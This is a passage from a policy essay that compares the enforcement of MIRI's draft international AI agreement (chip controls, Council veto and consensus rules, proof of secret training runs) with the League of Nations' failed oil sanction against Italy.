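The United States cannot cut off chip supplies alone, because ASML and TSMC are foreign companies. If China broke the agreement, the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments would have to accept lost sales and risk Chinese retaliation. They would probably ask what protection they would get in return, as France asked Britain about protection on the Rhine. Taiwan would be in the greatest danger, since China claims it as its own territory. If the United States broke the agreement, Taiwan would have to withhold chips from the country it relies on for defence.

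Companies would object too. Before the Shenzhen summit, The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) predicted that American technology executives would press for more leniency for their businesses in China. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that earlier economic pressure between the United States and China failed because of their deep commercial ties. It argues that the prospects are better for AI, because only about two dozen laboratories work at the frontier, but that the opportunity is shrinking as commercial networks grow.

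A coalition of smaller countries might avoid depending on either power, but Leicht objects in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that one such plan has "no off-ramps" and that its members would gain a great deal by defecting. The League had a milder form of this problem, since any country that kept selling oil would have gained customers from those that stopped.

MIRI's draft also gives the accused more protection than the Covenant gave Italy. Italy voted against the League's finding but could not stop fifty other governments from acting on it. The draft requires consensus for every proactive decision of the Executive Council, and its voting rules do not make an accused member recuse itself. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres, a finding against itself or a call for sanctions. The remaining members could still impose sanctions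 separately, but they could end up waiting for one another, as League members and the United States did over oil.

The veto could help the enforcers in one respect. The technical body must authorise every sale of AI chips, and each Council member can veto its decisions. If this power covers individual sales, the United States could block a shipment to China, and China could block one to the United States. Nobody at the League of Nations had such a power, so Romanian and Dutch suppliers could sell Italy oil until their own governments forbade it.

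### Reasons for restraint and for firmness

A violation would probably be harder to prove than the invasion of Ethiopia, which happened in public and which the League condemned within days. The only evidence of a secret training run might be disputed intelligence, and governments that wanted to avoid a confrontation could ask for another technical study. The draft sets deadlines of hours and days for the accused but none for the Council's finding. Most of the delay in 1935 came from the governments that would have had to impose the oil sanction, so a deadline for them would be more useful.

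The best reason to expect firmer action is that a violation would endanger the enforcers. Ethiopia's independence hardly mattered to British interests, whereas a dangerous AI project anywhere could threaten every country. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that great powers will use force for this reason. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, but concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop. If the two governments ever signed an agreement, they would presumably have become much more worried, but that concern could fade, as enthusiasm for the Covenant did between 1919 and 1935.

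The rough calculation used earlier for the oil sanction allowed a rise of only five percentage points in the risk of attack. It assumed an even chance of success and treated the harm to be prevented as a tenth as bad as the worst retaliation. If the enforcers thought an unchecked AI project was as bad as the worst retaliation, they could accept a rise of up to fifty points with the same chance of success. But if the offender already had most of the chips it needed, and the embargo had only a one in twenty chance of stopping it, the limit would fall back to five. Higher stakes would do little to justify a chip embargo that came too late to work, though they might make sabotage or bombing more attractive.

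Rules agreed beforehand could make a difference if they took effect without a new decision. The oil sanction required the Committee of Eighteen to choose a starting date, so any government could hold it up by asking for more time. Under MIRI's draft, a country outside the agreement would get no chips unless the technical body made an exception, so delay would leave the restriction in place. The draft is weaker against a member that cheats without leaving, because it allows sales between members by default.

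The response to Iran's nuclear programme is a more recent reason to expect governments to act firmly. The UN imposed sanctions on Iran, the United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged its centrifuges, and both countries bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not cut off supplies that American factories needed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. Neither case shows that governments would act as firmly against the United States or China.

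The enforcers might also respond to a violation by joining the race to superintelligence themselves. MIRI warns that countries with their own chips might abandon the agreement if they doubted that anyone could stop a forbidden project. A government that had lost faith in the agreement could start training its own superintelligence the same week. Britain had no similar reason to copy Italy, because it had nothing to gain by invading Ethiopia itself.
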